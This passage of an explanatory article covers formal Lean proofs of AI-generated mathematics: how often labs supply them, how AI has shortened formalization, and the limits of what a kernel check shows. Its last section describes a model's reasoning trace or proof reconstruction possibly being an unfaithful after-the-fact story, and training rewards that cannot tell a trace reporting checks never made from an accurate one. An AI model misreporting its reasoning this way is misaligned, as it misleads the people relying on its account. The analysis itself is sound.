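Formal proofs are now common for the most prominent AI results but far from universal. OpenAI supplied them for all ten results it released in August 2026. By late November, it had supplied them for only about 42% of the main results in its much larger October release. Buckmaster was stricter with his earlier work on fluids. He published three results that had Lean proofs and held back a fourth until its verification was complete, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

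Until recently, formal proof took too much labour to be practical for most new mathematics. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum in 2025 (*Beweisprüfer und KI*) that formalizing a one-page textbook proof took days or weeks, even when Lean already had all the necessary definitions. Thomas Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, ran from 2003 to 2014.

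AI has cut this time drastically. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's agents turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines. That is roughly 2,000 lines per page. But the Riemann proof shrank by more than 99%, so these totals may reflect how AI systems write Lean more than how much code the mathematics needs.

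Writing trustworthy statements now takes longer than formalizing many of the proofs. The 50 *Annals* statements took ten months to write. Within seven weeks of their release, AI systems had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them. The team did not control how much help the systems had, and all the theorems already had published proofs to follow.

The 50 papers were also among the easiest to state. The journal published 207 papers in the period, and the team formalized 36 of the 40 whose statements they had rated easiest but none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. They formalized 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics but only 8 of the 54 in algebraic geometry. In several fields, including symplectic geometry, Mathlib lacked so many basic definitions that recent theorems were often impossible to state. Someone who wants a formal proof in these fields must first write the definitions, and a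 mistake in any of them could make every later statement wrong.

### What a formal proof leaves unknown about the model

A formal proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms. It provides no evidence about how the model found the theorem. Lean accepts this one-line proof, for example:

```
example : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
```

The `norm_num` procedure does the arithmetic, and the kernel checks the result. The kernel would accept this line whether the model had struck out the 6s in its reasoning trace, divided top and bottom by 16, or recalled the answer. The trace is not part of the file, so the kernel's check doesn't show whether the trace is faithful.

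The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Human auditors could not fully verify one chapter in OpenAI's August release because it was too compressed, although OpenAI had supplied a formal proof of the result. In such a case, a mathematician can rely on the theorem but not on its written explanation.

The same release included another document in which a model reconstructs how each proof was developed. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the reconstruction draws on reasoning traces OpenAI did not publish. Readers can check the written proofs against the Lean code, but they cannot check the reconstruction without those traces. It could be a plausible story that a model composed afterwards, and the ten valid Lean proofs do not make that less likely.

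Rewarding a model in training when Lean accepts its proof has the same limitation, because the reward depends only on the finished file. A trace that reports checks the model never made gets the same reward as an accurate one if both end in code that compiles. Using Lean does prevent the model from being rewarded for flawed steps that a language-model verifier would miss, as long as the kernel is sound and the statement is right.
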